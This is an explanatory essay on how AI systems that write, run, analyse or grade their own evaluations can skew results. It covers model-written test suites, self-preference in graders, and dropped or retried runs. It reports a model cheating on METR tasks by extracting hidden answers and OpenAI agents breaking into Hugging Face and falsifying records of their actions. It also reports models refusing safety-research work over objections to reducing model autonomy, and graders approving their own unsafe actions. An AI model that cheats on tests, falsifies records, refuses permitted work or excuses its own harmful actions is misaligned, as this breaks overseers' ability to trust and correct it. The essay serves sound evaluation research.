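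In October 2025 Anthropic found models poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations, so people still had to supply the ideas. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* now comes with more than 170 seeds. As long as people write the seeds, they largely determine which situations a test covers. Models have improved a lot in the past year, so developers may already be letting them write the seeds too.

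According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. That reduces Anthropic's control over the tool, though a Claude auditor and a Claude target can still share blind spots.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives the model more of the work. The researcher describes a behaviour, and a model explains what to look for, invents the scenarios, plays the user and tools, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Claude Opus 4.1 did all of this for the benchmarks released with Bloom. One of those benchmarks measures whether a model favours itself when it should be neutral, and Opus 4.1 was also one of the models tested on it.

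To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet models hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as flattering the user, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as often. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand, and Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs.

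This is good evidence that one Claude model can write tests that expose faults in another. However, Bloom received the same description of each quirk as the quirky model did. The experiment shows that Bloom can detect a fault that someone has already described, which is easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

The results also depended on which model played the user or wrote the questions. When GPT-5 played the user instead of Opus 4.1, the difference between the normal model and one that grew steadily more enthusiastic shrank from about six points to one. Among models asked to write political questions, Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant, while GPT-5's were largely neutral.

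### How the choice of items changes the score

Let f(x) be the probability that the evaluated system fails in situation x. Let P(x) be how often x occurs among the situations of interest, and Q(x) how often it occurs in the suite that the system wrote. The gap between the expected score and the true failure rate is

gap = Σ Q(x)f(x) − Σ P(x)f(x) = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] f(x).

Suppose 80% of a coding model's jobs involve bugs it can repair (type A) and 20% involve bugs it can't repair with the tools it has (type B). It falsely claims success in 1% of type A jobs and 30% of type B jobs, so its true rate of false claims is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. If the model writes the test suite and makes only 2% of the items type B, the expected result is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%, even if every item is well written and every answer is correctly graded.

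With two types, the gap is the difference in the share of type B multiplied by the difference in failure rates, here −18% × 29 points, or −5.2 points. An unbalanced suite therefore does little harm if the system fails about equally often on every type, but it is a problem when the writer leaves out the situations where the system does worst.

A suite can also mislead when someone uses it only to compare models. Anthropic says Petri's absolute scores are rarely useful but its relative scores are generally informative. Suppose a second coding model makes false claims in 3% of jobs of each type. It is more honest than the first model, whose rate is 6.8%, but it looks worse on the first model's suite, where the first model's rate is 1.6%.

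If an outsider can label every item by type and knows how common each type is in real use, they can correct the score by reweighting it, but the result is less precise. A suite of 1,000 items would contain only 20 of type B, so the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 jobs drawn at random from real use.

Labels can also be too coarse to show differences within a type. Suppose the model makes 20% of its suite type B but chooses mild cases, in which it makes false claims only 5% of the time. The expected overall rate of false claims is then 1.8%, and reweighting doesn't change it because the mix already looks correct.

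### Whether models do better on their own tests

The first sign of this in safety testing dates from 2023. *SafetyBench*, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, includes some that ChatGPT generated, and the paper reports that ChatGPT had an advantage on those.

Two studies from 2025 measured the effect across several models. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding and then answer them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-written benchmark. The average advantage on a model's own benchmark was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, an advantage of 0.103 is about six percentage points.

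Yuan and colleagues tried to separate three sources of this advantage. In mathematics, rewriting human-written questions in the model's own style added 0.021, using the model's choice of questions added 0.025, and replacing the human answer key with the model's own added 0.092. A model that gets an answer wrong when it writes the key will often make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the mistake then counts as correct. The three figures add up to more than 0.103, so they are only a rough breakdown. Yuan and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini in place of human annotators to measure the effect of question choice.

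Yuan and colleagues found a small effect of question choice, but they asked for a fixed number of questions on each sub-topic, such as algebra, which left the models little room to change the mix. Someone who asks for "a test of honesty in coding" leaves far more to the writer, so the small effect is weak evidence that gaps like the one in the coding example are rare.

Their remedy was to pool questions from several models and give more weight to the benchmarks that agreed best with the pool. Together with some changes to the individual questions, this reduced the average advantage from 0.113 to 0.009 over a wider set of tasks and methods. Asking each model to reconsider its answer key after seeing the other models' answers helped much less. In mathematics, that step alone reduced the advantage only from 0.121 to 0.111. Pooling works because the models have different weaknesses, so it can't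 remove a weakness they all share.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English. Each model ranked itself first on average when it both wrote and graded the test.

To isolate the effect of writing the test, Xu and colleagues graded with a separate translation metric. Each model still ranked higher on its own tests than on the other models' tests, by 0.12 places out of three for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT and 0.09 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, these figures rose to 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55, so most of Claude's advantage came from grading.

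The advantage seems to arise partly because models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. More than a fifth of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than rival models translated them. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the advantage.

Xu and colleagues describe the bias as near zero when the models wrote general chat prompts in English and Korean. That is fair for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 places in both languages, almost as much as in Bemba. Writing the test in a language the model knows well may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

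Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, and neither tested safety. They show that the effect exists, but their numbers are a poor guide to how much a current model would favour itself in a test of honesty.

Benchmark builders now try to design their tests to avoid this problem. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand people's movements in first-person video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write questions and as one of the models tested. Gemini could only fill in fixed templates, and the answers came from existing annotations of the videos, which addresses the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. *SOMA* also removed questions that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without the video, but this rule would keep a question that only Gemini could guess.

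### Blind spots and deliberate avoidance

These studies are evidence that a model can have blind spots as a test writer without intending to raise its score. It repeats its own mistakes or writes what comes easily to it. Xu and colleagues asked models to write each text together with its translation, instead of the text alone. Gemini's translation error on Bemba fell from 8.5 to 2.7, while GPT's and Claude's fell only slightly. Xu and colleagues conclude that models avoid texts they can't translate well. "Avoid" may suggest more purpose than is needed, because a model that has to supply a translation will naturally choose sentences it can translate. Simpler text that was easier for every model would also have produced the same drop.

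Deliberate avoidance would mean that the system identifies situations where it fails and leaves them out to pass. Dev and colleagues mention this as a worry about future models, which might write "softball questions" or hide hints for other models in the answer choices, but they don't claim to have seen it. The faulty hints they found in the older questions look like careless writing.

An evaluator could distinguish an innocent blind spot from self-protection by asking a system for many test suites, each time randomly telling it that the suite will test either the system itself or an unrelated model. The evaluator would then run the system on all of the suites. A system with an innocent blind spot should write equally easy tests either way, while one that protects itself should write easier tests when it expects to take them. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out self-protection, because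 the system may have guessed the purpose of the experiment or may protect other models too.

Which remedies work depends on whether the bias is innocent or deliberate. Asking for more variety, or pooling tests from several writers, can reduce an innocent bias. But a system that was deliberately hiding a weakness could write varied tests and still leave out the cases that would reveal it.

### What an outsider can do

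The most direct remedy is to draw test items at random from real use. Q then equals P, so the expected gap is zero whatever the system's weaknesses are, even if it is hiding them. The difficulty is mostly practical. Records of real use contain private conversations, and an agent's task often can't be repeated without the files and accounts it worked on. Before release, a new model has no such records. An outsider could use the jobs people gave its predecessor, but people tend to give a better model harder work.

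An outsider can instead write a separate set of items and keep it from the system and its developer. Even a small held-out set can expose a serious gap. If 300 items match the real mix in the coding example, the expected result is 6.8% with a margin of error of about 3 points, enough to cast doubt on a reported 1.6%. The held-out set will reflect its author's idea of what matters, and the faults in the human-written questions from 2022 show that people write bad items too. The set also has to stay secret, or developers may train on it.

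Planting known faults in a copy of the model tests the suite itself. In the coding example, an outsider could alter a copy to falsely claim success only on database jobs, then run both versions on the suite that the original model wrote. If the scores are the same, the suite probably contains few database jobs. Gupta and colleagues told the suite's writer what the fault was in their experiment, but the outsider shouldn't. A handful of planted faults can't establish much. Even if a suite finds ten out of ten, it could miss up to 26% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence.

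The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n when n is large because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So 300 random items without a failure support the claim that the system fails less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1%.

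This rule is valid only for items drawn independently from the situations of interest. A suite of 100 items that the coding model wrote, with two of type B, would give a clean result about 18% of the time. Anyone who applied the rule to that result would conclude that the rate is below 3%, when it is 6.8%. A suite of 100 jobs drawn at random from real use would give a clean result less than 0.1% of the time.

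The 3/n bound on the failure rate assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader passes 40% of bad outputs, the bound rises to 5/n. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in real use.

Even when all of this holds, the bound is too weak for rare and severe failures. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database once in 100,000 jobs. At a million jobs a day, it would delete about ten databases daily. A test with 1,000 random jobs would have a 1% chance of catching the failure, and it would take about 300,000 jobs without a deletion to support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000.

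For failures like these, evaluators have to search for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample. Model-written scenarios are useful because a model can produce thousands of them, and if the agent deletes a database in a realistic one, it hardly matters who wrote the scenario. If the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the scenarios aren't a random sample of real use.

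## When the system runs the tests and analyses the results

Once the test items are finished, someone has to set time limits, decide what happens after a crash, choose which runs count and summarise what the system did before a score is published. A model that writes the harness or cleans the data makes many of these choices itself. Each can look routine, but even a small one can change the result by more than the margin of error.

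### Which runs count

Suppose an AI agent succeeds in 160 of 200 runs, a success rate of 80%. Whoever analyses the results labels 20 of the 40 failures "infrastructure errors", meaning that the testing machines were at fault, not the agent, and drops them. The success rate rises to 160 out of 180, or 88.9%. The usual margin of error does not account for the dropped runs. For 160 successes in 180 runs it is about 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 84.3% to 93.5%, which excludes the original 80%.

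Dropping 20 runs at random would do no such harm. They would contain about 16 successes and 4 failures, which leaves 144 out of 180, still 80%. In general, if p is the success rate over all runs, and the analyst drops a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, then

reported rate = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

In the example p is 0.8, a is 0 and b is 0.5. The rate stays correct only if a equals b.

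If the machines did break down, nobody knows how those 20 runs would have ended. The true rate could be anything from 80%, if all 20 would have failed, to 90%, if all would have succeeded. Reporting 88.9% assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case where that assumption was wrong. Anthropic's engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power, and kept everything else the same. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Dropping the crashed runs under the strictest limits would have raised a score of, say, 60% to 63.7%.

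The agent can also cause the crash. On one task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-analysis packages, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the calculation from scratch, which needs much less memory. Whether such a run ends in an "infrastructure error" depends on how the system behaves, so dropping it lets the system's tendencies affect which results are kept.

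Raising the limits further changed what the test measured. The success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now use approaches that tighter limits had ruled out. The score rose by 6 points in total between the strictest limits and no limits. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the two setups match.

Time limits can favour one model over another in the same way. Version 4.0 of the Terminal-Bench benchmark adopted Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours, which the strongest models rarely use up. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, so a shorter limit would probably have lowered its score more than Opus 5's.

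Retrying only the failed tasks raises a score. If an agent has a 0.8 probability of success on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the harness retries each failure once, the expected score is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. In practice the gain is smaller because the agent fails some tasks every time. An analyst can also gain a few points, without changing any code, by running the whole test several times and reporting the best result. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. A score based on one run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

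### Three time horizons for one model

Deciding how to count a run in which the system cheated is harder, and the decision can matter far more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it from a suite of software tasks of different lengths.

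METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three different rules for handling cheating runs.

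| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes tasks within the rules, although it may have cheated on some tasks it could have completed honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solving problems when it may only have found the answers.

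Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on similar runs, but a model probably cheats most where it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Short tasks can't distinguish a horizon of 11 hours from one of 270, so the estimate became extremely uncertain, with an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

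Even 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound on what the model can do honestly, because METR can only mark down the cheating it detects, and any it missed counts as success. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have changed all three figures.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and relied little on the time-horizon test that was meant to support it.

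### A model in charge of the sessions

A model that runs a test as a conversation makes choices throughout. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's extension of Petri to find out whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also ran every session as the auditor, including those in which it was the target.

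The researchers built each scenario from four settings:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the job, such as generating training data or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the target itself or some other model
- whether the target worked alone or with a user.

Every scenario gave the target opportunities to do the job badly on purpose.

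Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a small share of the runs. The researchers read some of these and judged them all to be false alarms. In most, the tested model had done something less than ideal and given a reasonable justification. However, reading flagged runs can't reveal sabotage that the grader missed, and the researchers had no confirmed cases on which to tune the grader, so how often it misses sabotage is unknown.

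Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do the work, mainly because they objected to its purpose, such as reducing a model's autonomy. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had agreed. If half of 200 runs end in refusal, a finding of no sabotage rests on only 100 runs.

The number of refusals also depended on how Sonnet 4.5 ran the sessions. Its instructions gave finding misalignment as its ultimate goal, and it sometimes changed harmless tasks to serve that goal. It turned a project on improving mathematical performance into one on training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and the targets sometimes refused the new task. When the researchers removed this pressure from the instructions, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 as a target but rose slightly for the early Opus 4.5.

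In the sessions where the target worked alone, it received a standard reminder to continue if it stopped before finishing. Sonnet 4.5 had to send at least five reminders before it could start again, and both models sometimes complied after two or three. A harness that ended the session at the first refusal would have recorded less compliance.

Sonnet 4.5 often rewound a conversation when the target refused or said that it might be in a test, which left several branches for one scenario. If the target mentions testing in only the first two of three branches, an analyst who checks just the last branch records no evaluation awareness, one who looks for it in any branch records it, and one who averages over the branches gets 67%.

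Souly and colleagues measured all three, and awareness was generally lower in last branches, as one would expect if the model running the session keeps rewinding until the target stops voicing suspicion. That model might also stop rewinding because it has overlooked the target's suspicion, though the researchers expect this effect to be minor with current models.

Overall, when the models reasoned before answering, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The rate for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

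When the institute's software simulated ordinary coding jobs, the Claude models could hardly tell the results from real sessions. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high, so a model might have behaved well because it suspected a test. A model might also sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. All four models date from 2025 and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the clean result is weak evidence about current systems.

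### Delegated analysis of the Hugging Face incident

After the runs, someone has to work out what the records mean, and there may be far too many for people to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI, on terms agreed with the company, investigating how the agents had behaved and why. They report what they found and how much of the work they had to delegate in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

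The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, traced messages to their senders, estimated when each action took place and picked out passages for the researchers to read. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches the researchers didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis.

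About 5% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigation included the model's analysis of its own conduct.

Wijk and colleagues rated the analysis agents' judgement and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception failed to find cases in which agents had falsified records of their own actions. The researchers came across some of these cases in follow-up work, and a targeted search found at least 96.

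GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent, based on the same model, review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. The second review made this account worse, as we would expect if agents based on the same model make the same mistakes.

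The researchers didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have detected a lie. In an August post on X, quoted by Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He and his colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

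Spot checks were difficult because a single message or passage rarely made sense without its context. Comparing the agents' work with answers that someone else had was more informative. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the analysis agents helped reconstruct the times from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. The researchers then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten that fell between such moments.

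Ten correct estimates are too few to rule out occasional serious errors. In a much larger test, about 139,000 known times were hidden and estimated from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Most of these known times lay close together, so the test provided little evidence of accuracy in stretches of a transcript with few clock readings.

An analysis agent also checked for missing records. During the second visit, it took 100 random messages and tried to find the sender of each in the about 285 transcripts that the researchers then had. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the senders of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. The agent had missed half of these, but it was right that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed this with about 300 messages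 and then provided a fuller set of transcripts. With that set, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that produced them.

### Safeguards and the faults they catch

Fixing the analysis rules before anyone sees the results prevents an analyst from choosing which runs to exclude based on how the score would change. In the 200-run example, the rules could require that a program identify crashes from the machines' error logs alone, without access to the grades, and that the published result include both extremes, 80% and 90%. Fixing the rules in advance gives less protection if the evaluated system wrote them and could predict which errors it tends to cause. It also can't make a weak measurement reliable. METR already had a standard rule for cheating, but its result for GPT-5.6 Sol was still not robust.

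Freezing the harness code makes any changes after testing begins detectable. A developer can publish a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and outsiders can later check it against the code that ran. But harnesses need repairs, so testers also need a rule for how to treat earlier results after a repair.

Terminal-Bench has such a rule. Its maintainers require new runs after a change to the tasks, tools or computing resources. A change to the grading only requires regrading the old runs, and a change to the documentation requires neither. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resource limits, so it required new runs. Freezing the code also preserves any mistakes already in it, including any that the evaluated system made if it debugged the harness beforehand, as Opus 4.6 did.

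Complete, unaltered logs expose runs that someone has dropped or edited. Suppose the harness numbers 200 runs before they start and saves each record where nobody can overwrite it. An outsider who sees results for only 180 can then ask about the other 20.

Such storage will also preserve a false record, so the records have to come from a machine that the evaluated system can't control. In the Hugging Face investigation, more than 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The cases found were small experiments and easy to spot. The researchers looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but a skilful enough one might leave no trace in the transcript.

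A rerun by another party can reveal an unreported choice, such as a hidden retry, or something unusual about the original machines. The two scores will rarely match exactly. Given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a gap of two or three points means little, but if the developer reported 88.9% and the rerun gives 80%, the difference needs an explanation.

If the other party uses the same harness, the rerun will repeat its bugs, so it helps to change the software as well. In January, METR (2026) replaced its in-house evaluation software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and repeated its own measurements of 14 models. The estimates changed somewhat but mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error. METR also changed its set of tasks at the same time, so the comparison is only modest evidence that the old software was sound.

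Another party can also repeat just the analysis from the stored logs, which takes far fewer resources than running the system again. This can catch oversights like the missed senders in the Hugging Face investigation, but it can't recover anything that wasn't logged. People or a different model should do the second analysis, since another copy of the same model is likely to overlook the same things.

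## When the system grades itself or a close relative

Self-preference is the extra credit that a grader gives its own outputs over equally good outputs from elsewhere. For outputs of true quality q,

self-preference = E[grade | own output, quality q] − E[grade | other output, quality q],

where E stands for the average. Suppose a model grades reports of bug repairs, all of them false and equally hard to see through. If it passes 40% of the false reports it wrote and 25% of those another model wrote, its self-preference on false reports is 15 percentage points.

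Researchers have often reported how frequently a model picks its own answer when it sees two answers side by side. This win rate doesn't measure self-preference, because a model that picks its own answer in 70% of pairs shows no bias if its answer is better in those pairs.

Subtracting how often a grader's own answers are better from how often it picks them doesn't isolate favouritism, because ordinary error can also create a gap. Suppose a grader picks the worse answer in 20% of pairs, whoever wrote it. If its own answers are better in 30% of pairs, it picks them in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%, which is 8 points too often and looks like favouritism. If its own answers are better in 70% of pairs, the same error rate makes it pick them in 62%, which is 8 points too rarely and looks like bias against itself.

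### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examined whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarised news articles from two collections. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and judged separately which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

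The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two collections, the GPT models then preferred whichever summary carried their own label.

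Panickssery and colleagues accept that a correlation doesn't prove that self-recognition causes self-preference. They also had no human judgments of which summary was better, which is a bigger gap. They argued that bias was visible anyway, because the rates at which two models chose their own summaries over each other's added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 chooses its own summary over Llama's 70% of the time and Llama chooses its own over GPT-4's 50% of the time, at least one of them is overrating its own summaries.

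But a grader that guesses also picks its own summary half the time. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, so it was responding mostly to position. A total above 100% could therefore arise without favouritism.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' verdicts with people's. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, and had eight models judge the pairs that included their own reply. They measured bias as a model's rate of agreement with people when people preferred its reply, minus its rate when they preferred the other reply. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time (1,852 of 1,960 pairs) when people preferred its reply and 42.5% of the time (118 of 278) when they preferred the other. Its gap of 52 points was the largest of the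 eight, and three of the models had a negative gap.

That gap probably overstates GPT-4's bias, because people make mistakes too. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 95% of pairs and voters pick the worse reply 10% of the time. Voters would prefer the other reply in 14% of pairs, and about two-thirds of those votes would be mistakes. A perfect judge with no bias would agree with voters 99% of the time when they chose GPT-4's reply and 32% of the time when they didn't, a gap of 67 points.

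Wataoka and colleagues also proposed a cause that doesn't require recognition. A model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Text that a model wrote tends to have low perplexity for that model.

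Most of the judges the researchers could test favoured low-perplexity replies more strongly than people did. When perplexity was the same, whether the judge had written the reply made little difference for most of them. This suggests that the judges were rewarding familiar text, which includes their own. The explanation is untested for GPT-4, the model with the largest gap, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities.

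If familiarity is the cause, removing the author's name from an output won't help. Outputs from a close relative of the grader should also get inflated grades, since similar text is probably predictable to models with similar training.

### Deserved preference and the missing control

A cleaner test needs tasks with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair presented in both orders.

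Models that were better at solving problems were better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between the two skills. They also preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct about 97% of the time. But when only the other answer was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

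Both figures can be true because the judge seldom gave the wrong answer. Suppose that exactly one of the two models solved each of 1,000 problems, and that the judge solved 960 of them. If it prefers its own answer on 945 of those and on 34 of the 40 it got wrong, then about 97% of its preferences for itself are correct, but it has missed 34 of its 40 mistakes. The share of mistakes missed matters most to an evaluator who wants a grader to catch errors.

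Chen and colleagues called this harmful self-preference, but they hadn't shown that the judge chose those answers because it had written them. A model that can't solve a problem often fails to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions where the judge's own answer was the worse of the two and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. The judge then voted again, comparing the replacement with the same better answer. The difference between the two votes measures how much of the judge's preference depends on authorship.

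They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. GPT-4 had given nearly half its vote to its own news summaries when they were worse, but with the control, it gave even more of its vote to other models' worse summaries, by about 18 points on one collection and 23 on the other.

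The 89.6% average includes cases where the preference reversed, which count as reductions of more than 100% and offset cases where a bias remained. Qwen2.5-72B kept 31% to 40% of its measured self-preference, depending on the task. The remaining bias was 20 points in mathematics, 19 on multiple-choice questions and 10 in programming. Llama 3.3 70B kept 23 points on the multiple-choice questions and none in mathematics. Each estimate is based on 20 to 63 questions, because strong models make few mistakes to study.

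The control might also hide a preference for related models. If some of the replacement answers came from the judge's own model family, a preference for that family's style would raise both votes and cancel out.

Self-preference still looks real in some larger models, but it is much smaller than the early studies implied. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, but with the new control the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models got worse. All the graders in these studies are far less capable than today's models, so the results are a poor guide to how a model like Claude Opus 5.5 would grade itself.

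The rate of missed errors is still high after applying the control, however. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65% of its vote. The control removes 23 points, leaving the share it gave to other models' wrong answers at about 42%, even though a correct answer was beside them. Most of the problem would remain if the grader had no favouritism, and replacing it with an equally weak grader from another company would help only a little.

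### Grading an action just taken

In all of these studies, the grader receives a finished answer as if it came from elsewhere. But a coding agent often writes a change to a program and then, in the same conversation, rates the change or decides whether it is safe.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model rates the same action differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as something the user had supplied. In the other two formats, the model rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in reply to a follow-up question. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on tasks that included code repair and handling email.

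For code repair, the researchers ran each program's tests to see which patches (proposed code changes) worked. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen working patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, a measure called AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings given in a fresh conversation, 0.92 after a follow-up question and 0.89 in the same response. Most of the drop came from broken patches getting higher ratings.

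Some shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security hole planted through hidden instructions. In a simulated office, a Claude model sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

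Telling the model "you wrote this" in a fresh conversation typically changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered more. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help.

A developer who tests such a grader will probably use a fixed set of patches with known faults, because that is easy to repeat. The bias largely disappears in that test. When the researchers inserted another model's patches into the conversation as though the grader had written them, AUROC was 0.99 again. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, so a test on pre-written examples makes the grader look more reliable than it will be in use.

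The consequences can be worse than a fall from 0.99 to 0.89 suggests. Suppose the ratings of working and broken patches follow bell curves of equal width. If the AUROC on pre-written examples is 0.99, a developer could set a pass mark that lets through 5% of broken patches and rejects 5% of working ones. If the AUROC then falls to 0.89 because ratings of broken patches rise, the same pass mark lets through about 46% of them. Real ratings won't follow this pattern exactly, but a pass mark chosen on pre-written examples can be far too low.

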